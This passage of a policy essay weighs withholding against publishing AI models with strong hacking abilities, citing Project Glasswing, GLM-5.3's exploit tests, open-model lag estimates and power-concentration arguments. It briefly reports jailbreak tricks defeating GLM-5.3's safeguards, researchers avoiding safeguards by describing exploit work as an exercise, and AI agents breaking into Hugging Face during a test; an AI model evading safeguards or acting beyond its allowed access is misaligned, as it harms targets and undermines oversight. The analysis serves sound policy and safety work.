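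How much capability the public was missing depends on whether we mean finding software flaws or exploiting them. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program, and exploiting it means writing code that uses the mistake to break in. Attackers need both abilities, but defenders can do a lot with the first alone. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

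In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security company Aisle, which was promoting its own product, claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests.

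The jump in exploiting flaws has better support, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw it too. AISI builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of them. So Anthropic was never far ahead of every other company, though for a while its model was well ahead of any the public could download.

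### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

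Anthropic does not say how many of those 10,000 flaws partners fixed, but it gives figures for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers.

| Stage of the open-source scan, by 22 May | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that estimate that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws that proved to be real | 1,587 |
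| Flaws that people confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, including some sent unchecked at their request | 530 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14 per cent of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic points out that it was still early in the 90 days the industry normally allows for repairs, and that it probably missed some patches. But it also admits that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

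The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6 per cent. Its other figure, less than 1 per cent of everything the project had discovered, is an unfair comparison because the 97 patches are all in open-source projects, while the partners found most of the larger total in their own software and may have fixed those flaws without telling anyone.

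After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined the public ledger of Glasswing's findings and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates did not show when each finding became public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the flaws defenders had fixed by the time GLM-5.3 came out. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic was asking people to trust it is fair.

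Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its May update, which promotes Claude Security, a product that scans companies' code. The update says that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. If that is accurate, they fixed many more flaws with it than open-source maintainers fixed with the help of the withheld model. Anthropic attributes the difference to customers repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A head start is therefore most useful to organisations with enough engineers to fix the flaws they find.

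The 150 organisations that joined in June had about three months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, which is roughly the time the industry allows for fixing a single flaw.

### GLM-5.3 arrives

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then released the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short wait with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

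A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was, to their knowledge, the first that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as taking this as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open weights better. The delay may become a useful precedent, but two weeks cannot have protected many people. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, and maintainers had been taking about two weeks to fix a single serious bug.

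On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the model could build complete exploits on its own and whether simple tricks would get past its safeguards. In the exploit test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference could easily be due to chance.

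In the second test the tricks worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the technique and setting, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This result probably matters less than the first, because anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away. Better safeguards would mainly have stopped people who use the model through a service or lack the skill to retrain it.

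Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and a report that a free rival is dangerous could help it win customers and political arguments. But the report also implies that Anthropic's most famous model is no longer special, which a company would be unlikely to invent. CAISI had no product to sell, and its ranking supports part of the claim.

GLM-5.3 looks less impressive in tests of longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 seems to have nearly matched Mythos Preview at building an exploit, but there is less reason to think it matched the best closed models at completing an attack.

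By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. The lack of known attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But a criminal who runs the model on private computers leaves no record with Z.AI, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

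### When a repair helps the attacker

Defenders with a head start can also reveal flaws by fixing them, which Glasswing could not prevent. Developers of open-source software usually publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and attackers can study the correction to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could learn about flaws in Firefox this way.

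It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. The attacks could have stolen a file from a user who merely visited a prepared web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, mostly on building and testing their set-up, so an amateur could not have repeated it for $1,000. They triggered no safeguards at any provider, though they had described the task as a security exercise.

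Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 attacking Google Chrome and failed. They do not think this shows that Chrome is safe from a stronger open model or better instructions. They reported an unpublished flaw that the most recent Firefox attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

Finding thousands of flaws early therefore does not by itself make people safer. If defenders publish fixes faster than users receive them, some of the fixes will reveal flaws that attackers can exploit on computers that have not been updated. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but the researchers doubt that this is fast enough. A developer planning a head start for defenders should allow time for users to install the fixes as well as for defenders to write them.

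### How long the lag usually is

GLM-5.3 is only one model. Other comparisons give a better idea of what a developer should expect, but they measure different things. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares overall scores on an index of many abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks a model can complete.

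| Who measured it | When (2026) | Lag | What the lag compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | 4 months on average since January | Overall ability |
| AISI | July | 4 to 7 months | Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks |
| Mozilla | September | About 4.4 months | Length of task |
| Barry | October | 6 to 7 months | Combined score for hacking |
| Raschka | December | About 3 months | Overall ability |

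Raschka's method is the simplest to follow. He takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it suddenly drops.

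The meaning of Epoch AI's figure depends on the date from which it is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in late October that the best open model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from October gives the weeks around the announcement of Mythos Preview, which would make the lag about five months when Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August. If the count starts from August instead, GLM-5.3 matched only the closed models of January or February, and Mythos Preview was still ahead.

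Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This is the biggest gap in his figures for anyone judging a policy of withholding. His count for Fable 5 starts on 9 June, when the public could first use it, but Anthropic had a model of that class by 7 April at the latest. The delay that withholding achieved runs from the earlier date, so it may be at least nine weeks longer than a count from public release.

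On AISI's 70 short tasks, which range from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience, Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before. AISI also ran a longer test, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer such simulations, and nobody was defending the simulated network. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

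Downloadable models had been six to ten months behind at hacking through most of 2025. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, a lag of about five months. The gap had "broadly held", but the models people could download had become considerably more dangerous.

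Whether open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking or in general ability seems to depend on the tests and the model. The table appears to show a longer lag in hacking, but CAISI found the reverse when it tested GLM-5.2 in July. The model's overall ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026.

The measured lag can depend more on the choice of tests than on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by about four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train a model to do well on public questions, or the answers may turn up in its training data by accident. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag, and an open model may do worse when a criminal uses it on a real target than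 it did on the tests.

Even ten months is much shorter than the two years that *Thoughts on open source AI* imagines, in a scenario where withheld models would handle most of the defence against published ones.

### How rivals catch up

A rival can catch up for less than the first developer spent, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The rival sends the stronger model many tasks and trains its own model to produce answers like the ones it gets back. This avoids much of the trial and error. A weak model that solves a certain kind of problem only once in 50 tries needs about 50 attempts to produce one good example to learn from, while the stronger model may supply one at the first request.

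Companies rarely admit to distilling a competitor's model, and outsiders find it hard to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, at roughly half the running cost. That does not prove copying. Models with similar abilities can resemble each other for innocent reasons, such as training on the same public text, which now includes much writing by other models.

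Withholding a model makes distillation harder, because a rival needs the model's answers to train on. Hardly anyone outside the Glasswing organisations could use Mythos Preview, although unauthorised users reached it in April through a contractor's access. A publicly available model gives rivals many more chances to collect answers. Fable 5's safeguards pass dangerous requests to a weaker model, which may make Fable 5's hacking skill somewhat harder to copy. But much of hacking is programming, and a rival could still train on the model's answers to ordinary programming requests.

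According to Axios, Z.AI also trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A computer can often check whether an attack has worked, so a model can learn from its own successes and failures without using anyone else's answers. Keeping Mythos Preview's outputs secret would not have prevented this training.

News of a success can be useful to rivals even if they never see the model. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on training a model to hack, and would earn $300 million if it worked. If the company thinks the chance of success is 20 per cent, its expected earnings are $60 million, which is less than the cost, so it should not start. Then a competitor announces that it has trained such a model, without revealing how. If the company now puts its own chance at 80 per cent, its expected earnings rise to $240 million, well above the cost.

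A developer could avoid this by keeping the model's existence secret. But it could hardly have recruited 200 organisations to a defensive project without the news getting out, and secrecy would have left everyone else with no warning to prepare. A developer can't give defenders a head start without also revealing to its rivals that the model exists.

### Counting the months

Whether a developer should build a model it plans to withhold depends on how much sooner the public would get an equivalent because of it. Suppose that anyone could download an equivalent in 9 months if the developer didn't build the model. If the developer did build it, rivals would distil it or be encouraged by it, and the public would get an equivalent 4 months sooner, in month 5.

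Compared with not building the model, publishing it at once would expose people to its capabilities for 9 more months, and withholding it would expose them for 4 more. Withholding therefore prevents 5 of the 9 months. The other 4 result from building the model, even if nobody steals the weights.

Withholding still allows 4/9 of the harm of publishing, which corresponds to a q of 0.44 in the earlier calculation. If building had a benefit of 10 units, the upper limit of the intermediate zone would be 10 ÷ 0.44, or about 22 units of harm. If building brought the public equivalent forward by only 2 months, the limit would be 45 units.

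This leaves out what defenders do with the time. Suppose the danger lasts until month 21 in every case, because by then developers will have repaired or replaced most of the vulnerable software. People would then be exposed for 12 months if nobody built the model and for 16 if the developer built and withheld it. At 10 units of harm a month, not building the model would lead to 120 units of harm. Withholding it would lead to 160 if the head start didn't help defenders, but only 96 if it cut the monthly harm by 40 per cent. The head start has to cut the monthly harm by a quarter to make up for the 4 extra months.

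| Months by which building brings public equivalents forward | Defenders' head start | Cut in monthly harm needed for withholding to match not building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 months | None |
| 2 | 7 months | 14 per cent |
| 4 | 5 months | 25 per cent |
| 8 | 1 month | 40 per cent |

Defenders have to achieve more in less time if building the model speeds rivals up more. If building it brings equivalent models forward by 8 months, defenders would have to prevent 40 per cent of the harm in one month, which is hard to believe given the patching figures from Glasswing.

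One assumption behind the table favors building, namely that defenders would have had no head start if this developer had abstained. But if open models usually trail closed ones by 5 months, a public equivalent in month 9 implies that another company would have had a closed one in month 4. If that company had shared its model with defenders, they would have had the same 5 months to prepare, and the first developer would have added 4 months of exposure without giving them any more time. So the case for building is strongest for a developer with good reason to think that its rivals would not share their models with defenders.

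### Why nobody knows the 4

Any estimate of how much Mythos Preview sped others up is partly guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never built it. GPT-5.5 is evidence that Mythos Preview made little difference to the leading companies. OpenAI's model made a comparable jump in the same month, and OpenAI could not have planned, trained and tested it in the few weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

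Epoch AI's review suggests the opposite. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, the trend would have put that ability around November, and only in closed models. Z.AI's open model came close in August. The dates don't show whether Anthropic's success sped up Z.AI's work or the trend was about to accelerate anyway, with Mythos Preview as the first sign.

Companies' own forecasts do not help much either. In May Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and it was proved right within about three months. But a correct forecast does not show that rivals would have built such models as soon if Anthropic had not built its own. A developer that wants to build a model has an obvious reason to believe that doing so will not speed up its rivals, so it should at least work out what it would do if building the model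 sped them up by 4 or 8 months.

The delay may be easier to estimate for a single route, such as distillation. A developer can check which customers send requests useful for distillation and how much a small model improves when trained on the responses, but it can't measure how many research directors changed their plans after reading its announcement.

Withholding Mythos Preview was still giving defenders time in late June 2026, although some people think withholding stops mattering once open models are good enough. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI both placed at about the level of closed models from February. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had two more months before GLM-5.3, which is long enough to fix many flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published in late June, was prompted by a warning from the cybersecurity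 agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. It interpreted the agencies as believing that nobody could any longer confine hacking abilities like Mythos Preview's to well-meaning users, which was sensible to prepare for but a little early.

### Would a head start help in biology?

There is much less evidence about how quickly open models catch up in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and bad purposes. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the estimate of a few months in biology rests mainly on SaferAI's evaluation.

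If they are right, a head start allows far less preparation than it does in software. Suppose a new vaccine and the means to distribute it would take three years. If a developer withholds a model for 5 months before a public equivalent appears, people are then without that protection for 31 months, compared with 36 if the developer had published at once. If a software flaw takes two months to repair and the updates to be installed, the same 5 months could be enough to fix it before anyone attacks.

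Some biological defences are quicker. Companies that make synthetic DNA could check more orders within months if governments required it, and a withheld model might help them recognise dangerous sequences. But the American screening rule for federally funded scientists does not start until July 2027, so a 5-month delay that began in December 2026 would end about two months before it took effect.

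It also matters who would do the work. Glasswing gave the model to companies that owned the faulty software, employed people who could repair it and would lose customers if they did not. No company is responsible for the human immune system's weaknesses in the same way. A vaccine against a disease that does not yet exist has no customers, so a government would probably have to commit to paying for it while the threat was still hypothetical.

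Delay has some value even if nobody prepares. If a public model carried a 1 per cent chance each month of leading to a catastrophe, keeping it from the public for 5 months would avoid a risk of nearly 5 per cent. But the benefit comes only from having fewer dangerous months, and building the model may have added some by speeding up rivals. A developer that expects to speed its rivals up by 4 months, and expects nobody to build useful defences during the delay, would do better not to build the model unless it brings large benefits of its own.

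Developers of open models could delay those models from catching up in biology by filtering their training data, but only until one capable developer chose not to filter.

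## Is a dangerous capability safer with a few holders than with everyone?

Only a few companies, and any government that can give them orders, have a withheld capability until someone publishes an equivalent. Many people think this makes the danger worse. They question why anyone should trust a handful of executives or officials with a model that is too dangerous for the public.

In this version of the builder's-hands argument, the harm comes from only one company having the model. If the model lets that company dominate its rivals, its customers and its government, publishing it might help because they would have it too. Publishing would not help with a model that breaks out of its test environment, which is dangerous however many people have it.

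### Howard and Brooks

Jeremy Howard gave an early version of the objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which he wrote in 2023 against proposals to license the development of powerful models. His argument applies only if AI becomes enormously powerful, and goes roughly like this:

1. A powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people with full use of it will do no harm.
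2. A rule that demands such a guarantee therefore leaves the public with a narrow, filtered service, while the developer keeps the full model.
3. The full model is far more useful than the service, and it helps its holders build the next model faster, so the gap grows.
4. People who want money or power try to get full access by training their own model, stealing one, or rising to the top of an organisation that has one.
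5. Those who succeed could become more powerful than any state. In the past, such large differences in power have led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

The second step describes current practice fairly well. The public has Fable 5 with its safeguards, while the organisations in Project Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with the fifth. Howard thinks nobody can stop models from spreading, and he counts anyone who gets a copy from a friend or a criminal website among those who would have full access. If copies were that easy to get, many people would soon have full access, not just a powerful few. His argument works best if security keeps out most people but not the richest and most ruthless.

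Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at the image-generation company Stability AI, worried less about anyone seizing power than about everyone else becoming dependent. In AI Frontiers in August 2025, he warned of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". Renters could not check a model for hidden faults, adapt it freely to their work, or be sure that the supplier was not reading their data. Brooks would let developers publish even the most capable models by default. He would have governments restrict a model only if they had confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that they could not reduce at a lower cost.

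Brooks concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one. He also concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to build the best open models, and that they may soon stop giving them away. Users of a free model would then still depend on its maker for the next one. His evidence is also out of date. He wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year later anyone could download GLM-5.3. By his own standard, the case for restricting a hacking model is stronger now than when he wrote.

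In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) applies the objection to science. He argues that if the best researchers can reach the frontier only by joining "a handful of secretive labs", there is no longer an open research ecosystem.

### Publish it or don't build it

Someone who accepts the objection has ruled out withholding a model, but still has to choose between publishing it and not building it. We can compare these options using the earlier calculation, where A was the benefit of building the model minus any harm it does in its builder's hands. We now subtract the harm that comes from only a few people having the model separately, as C, instead of including it in A. Withholding is then worth A − C − qD, and publishing is worth A + B − D if publication removes C completely.

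With the earlier illustrative numbers (A = 10, B = 4 and a 10 per cent chance of escape) and C = 9, withholding is worth 1 − 0.1D and publishing is worth 14 − D.

| Harm if bad actors get the weights (D) | Value of publishing | Value of withholding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0.5 | Publish |
| 12 | 2 | −0.2 | Publish |
| 50 | −36 | −4 | Do not build |

Withholding is not the best choice here for any value of D. Two people can therefore agree entirely about concentrated power and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks D is 5 and the other thinks it is 50. But withholding is ruled out for every D only when C is above 8.6, which is nearly the whole benefit of building the model. If C were 2, withholding would still be the best choice for any D between about 6.7 and 80.

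Howard favours publishing because he thinks most people are decent and would use the models to protect one another. He also argues that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But a developer has to use a model to test it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Speaking to Lawfare, Brooks respectfully described the people who would choose not to build these models. They think nobody understands the models well enough to predict their capabilities, so nobody should develop them, let alone release them. Their worry is more about ignorance than about power, but their position would also rule out giving the models to a trusted few.

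### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. More than 200 eventually signed, among them OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models.

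The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to the attacks. They add that closed models can also fail, or fall into the wrong hands, without outsiders noticing, so relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

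The United States had provided an example of such a failure six weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order of 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check the nationality of every user of a shared service, so it switched both models off for all customers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that they stayed off for nearly three weeks. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that nobody could rely on American models.

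No government could have switched off published weights in this way, but the ability to switch a model off is also a large part of what makes withholding it safer. Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding about a minor weakness. If Fable 5 had turned out to be seriously dangerous, though, the same order would have shown why it was better not to publish it.

In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that they increase competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". In biology, he said, a capable model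 might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defense would take years even if everything went well. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build better models than the United States has, whether or not those models are open. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent that. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

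Both sides worry about too few people controlling AI. The signatories fear dependence on a few closed providers, while Amodei fears the Chinese government and says little in his reply about what American companies might do with superior models. Someone in a third country could reasonably fear all of them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open models as one of the few ways poorer countries can have AI that they control.

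The two sides also did not settle the hardest case, open models with dangerous capabilities. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic praised only open models without such capabilities, although the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. As far as he could tell, the letter did not address the problem either. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights within weeks.

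### Who gains from each answer

Everyone in the dispute had money at stake. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from any model that creates demand for its chips. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the letter, adds that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, and that Meta weakens its rivals' subscription businesses by giving models away. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), an executive at Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, says Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

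Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its value depends on customers paying for something they can't download free. The White House had also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to make Kimi K3. Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition.

It is easy to explain a company's position by its motives. On 25 July, 吕 explained OpenAI's absence from the letter as an attempt to protect its business, and OpenAI signed that same weekend. Forlini then suggested that OpenAI had supported open models because it feared that the government would start dictating which models companies could offer. Either explanation could be right, but if motives can explain both signing and not signing, they don't help much in deciding who has the better argument.

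### Attackers and defenders

The best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders comes from Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the July attack with closed models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the passwords in the attack records inside its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built on open models, told Forlini that "Defenders need the same capabilities" as attackers (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

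In this case, though, the attackers were agents running on OpenAI's unreleased models, and the defenders managed with an open model several months behind the best closed ones. That is a good argument for letting people download a reasonably capable model before they need it, but a poor one for publishing the model that is best at breaking into computers. Providers could also have solved part of the problem by approving incident responders in advance, although the responders would still have had to send sensitive data to the providers.

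Alexander is less worried than Amodei about bioterrorism, because most bioterrorists have been very bad at it. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by people outside governments is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks a small attack would come first and frighten governments into banning open models. But he admits that attempts are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning.

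Such a ban could stop the next release but could not recall the model used in the small attack, which might also be able to help with a much larger attack. Alexander's plan therefore works only if no new model is much more dangerous than the one before it.

So the claim that wide access helps defenders is fairly good for software and weak for biology, where nobody can simply install a patch.

### One copy or ten thousand

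How much harm someone can do with a model often depends on how many copies they can run. Suppose each copy needs eight chips. A company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies at once, while a hobbyist with eight chips can run one. If harm rose in proportion to the number of copies, 12,500 malicious hobbyists would do as much damage as one malicious company.

One copy of a model might be enough to advise someone on a biological weapon, while watching a whole population or speeding up a national weapons programme would take a great many. Publishing a model therefore spreads the biological danger to almost everyone, while the dangers that require thousands of copies stay mostly with those who have data centres. A few holders are much safer than millions when the danger is biological, but having few holders is a large part of the problem when the danger is surveillance or a seizure of power.

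*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a seizure of power might begin. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model, without oversight. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but the model could do much of their work, so a small group might be enough. The scenario is hypothetical, but it would weaken the protection antirez relies on, the need for many people to cooperate with a terrible policy.

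Giving more people access to the model would not simply restore that protection. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that hacking skill like Mythos Preview's reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. This helps plotters inside an AI company, and it will also help those outside once comparable models become public.

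Hostile governments also complicate the comparison between a few large holders and many small ones. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, another forum post, suggests that people worry too much about terrorists relative to a more central risk, that North Korea could become capable of killing billions. A government like North Korea's has scientists, laboratories and some computing power, so it could do far more with published weights than a lone criminal could. It may be able to steal a withheld model, but it wouldn't need to if the weights were published.

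### Do published weights check power?

Alexander thinks open weights could be the difference between people living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". But yeomen owned their land, and people who want to use a powerful model independently need hardware, which publishing the model does not give them. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent.

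Hardware matters more when a model gives better answers with more computing time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what would happen if most progress came from using more computing power to answer each question, and less from training. Users would have to pay for that computing themselves, so published weights would help both honest and malicious users less. Stolen weights would also be worth less, and richer users would get better answers from the same model.

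Ord offers a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computing power to answer a question improves results about as much as using five times as much to train the model. If a company can use 100 times as much computing power on each question as a small rival with the same weights, it gets results as good as if it had trained its model with about 25 times as much. The actual advantage varies by task, and some methods stop improving with more computing power after a certain point.

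*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the opposite effect: small models can do the work of larger ones if they use more computing power when they run. With one new technique, an open model with only 4 billion weights performed as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. People who want to misuse AI could therefore spend more on running an ordinary open model instead of tricking a closed one.

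Both effects are real, because a criminal and a company need different amounts of computing. A criminal may need only one good answer and can afford to spend heavily on it. Each of the Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000. A citizens' group countering a company that runs thousands of copies of a model would need to run thousands too.

Cheaper computing does not remove this imbalance. Gomes reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. A fall like that lets many more people afford a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving advice on a weapon. But power over others depends on having more computing than they do, and a company's money also buys 280 times as much.

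Published weights limit some kinds of power. If a supplier raises its prices, censors its model or loses its licence to operate, customers can switch to a model they run themselves. That protects them from ordinary commercial abuse, and it would have helped anyone who relied on Fable 5 in June. Published weights do much less to limit the power of a company that publishes last year's model while using a stronger one internally.

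This changes the earlier example, which assumed that publication removed all of C. If it removes only a quarter, publishing is worth 7.25 − D. The best choice is then to publish when D is below about 6.9, withhold when D is between 6.9 and 10, and not build when D is above 10. The model with a D of 12, which seemed worth publishing, is now not worth building. If the few get their power from hardware, the objection to concentration is a better reason for not building a dangerous model than for publishing it.

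### Sharing control without sharing the weights

A developer could give more people access to a withheld model through its own servers. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls Project Glasswing a sensible way to buy time for defenders, but objects that it let one private company decide, by its own criteria, who could prepare for attack. The post argues that a country is not fully sovereign if it needs an American company's permission to use the best defensive tools. Publishing clear criteria, allowing appeals and admitting more organisations would help.

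Each new organisation also gives intruders another way in. If every partner had an independent 0.5 per cent chance each year of letting an unauthorised person use the model, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 22 per cent with 50 partners and 63 per cent with 200. The developer could still cut off the intruder's access.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of release, with each model's level depending on a rigorous assessment of its risks rather than on "ideology or commercial pressure". It finds that developers currently have no common standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model. Brooks and Amodei are closer on testing than their general positions suggest. Amodei wants mandatory testing for the most capable models, and Brooks would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release if it proved necessary.

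But a test before release mainly shows what the public could do with a model, not what executives are already doing with it. To find that out, auditors would need to see who is using the internal model and for what, and executives must not be able to fire them for asking. Even a few such auditors could make a conspiracy much harder to hide. If a conspiracy needs three insiders and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, somebody will report it about half the time. If five auditors also see the evidence and are equally likely to speak up, the figure rises to 83 per cent.

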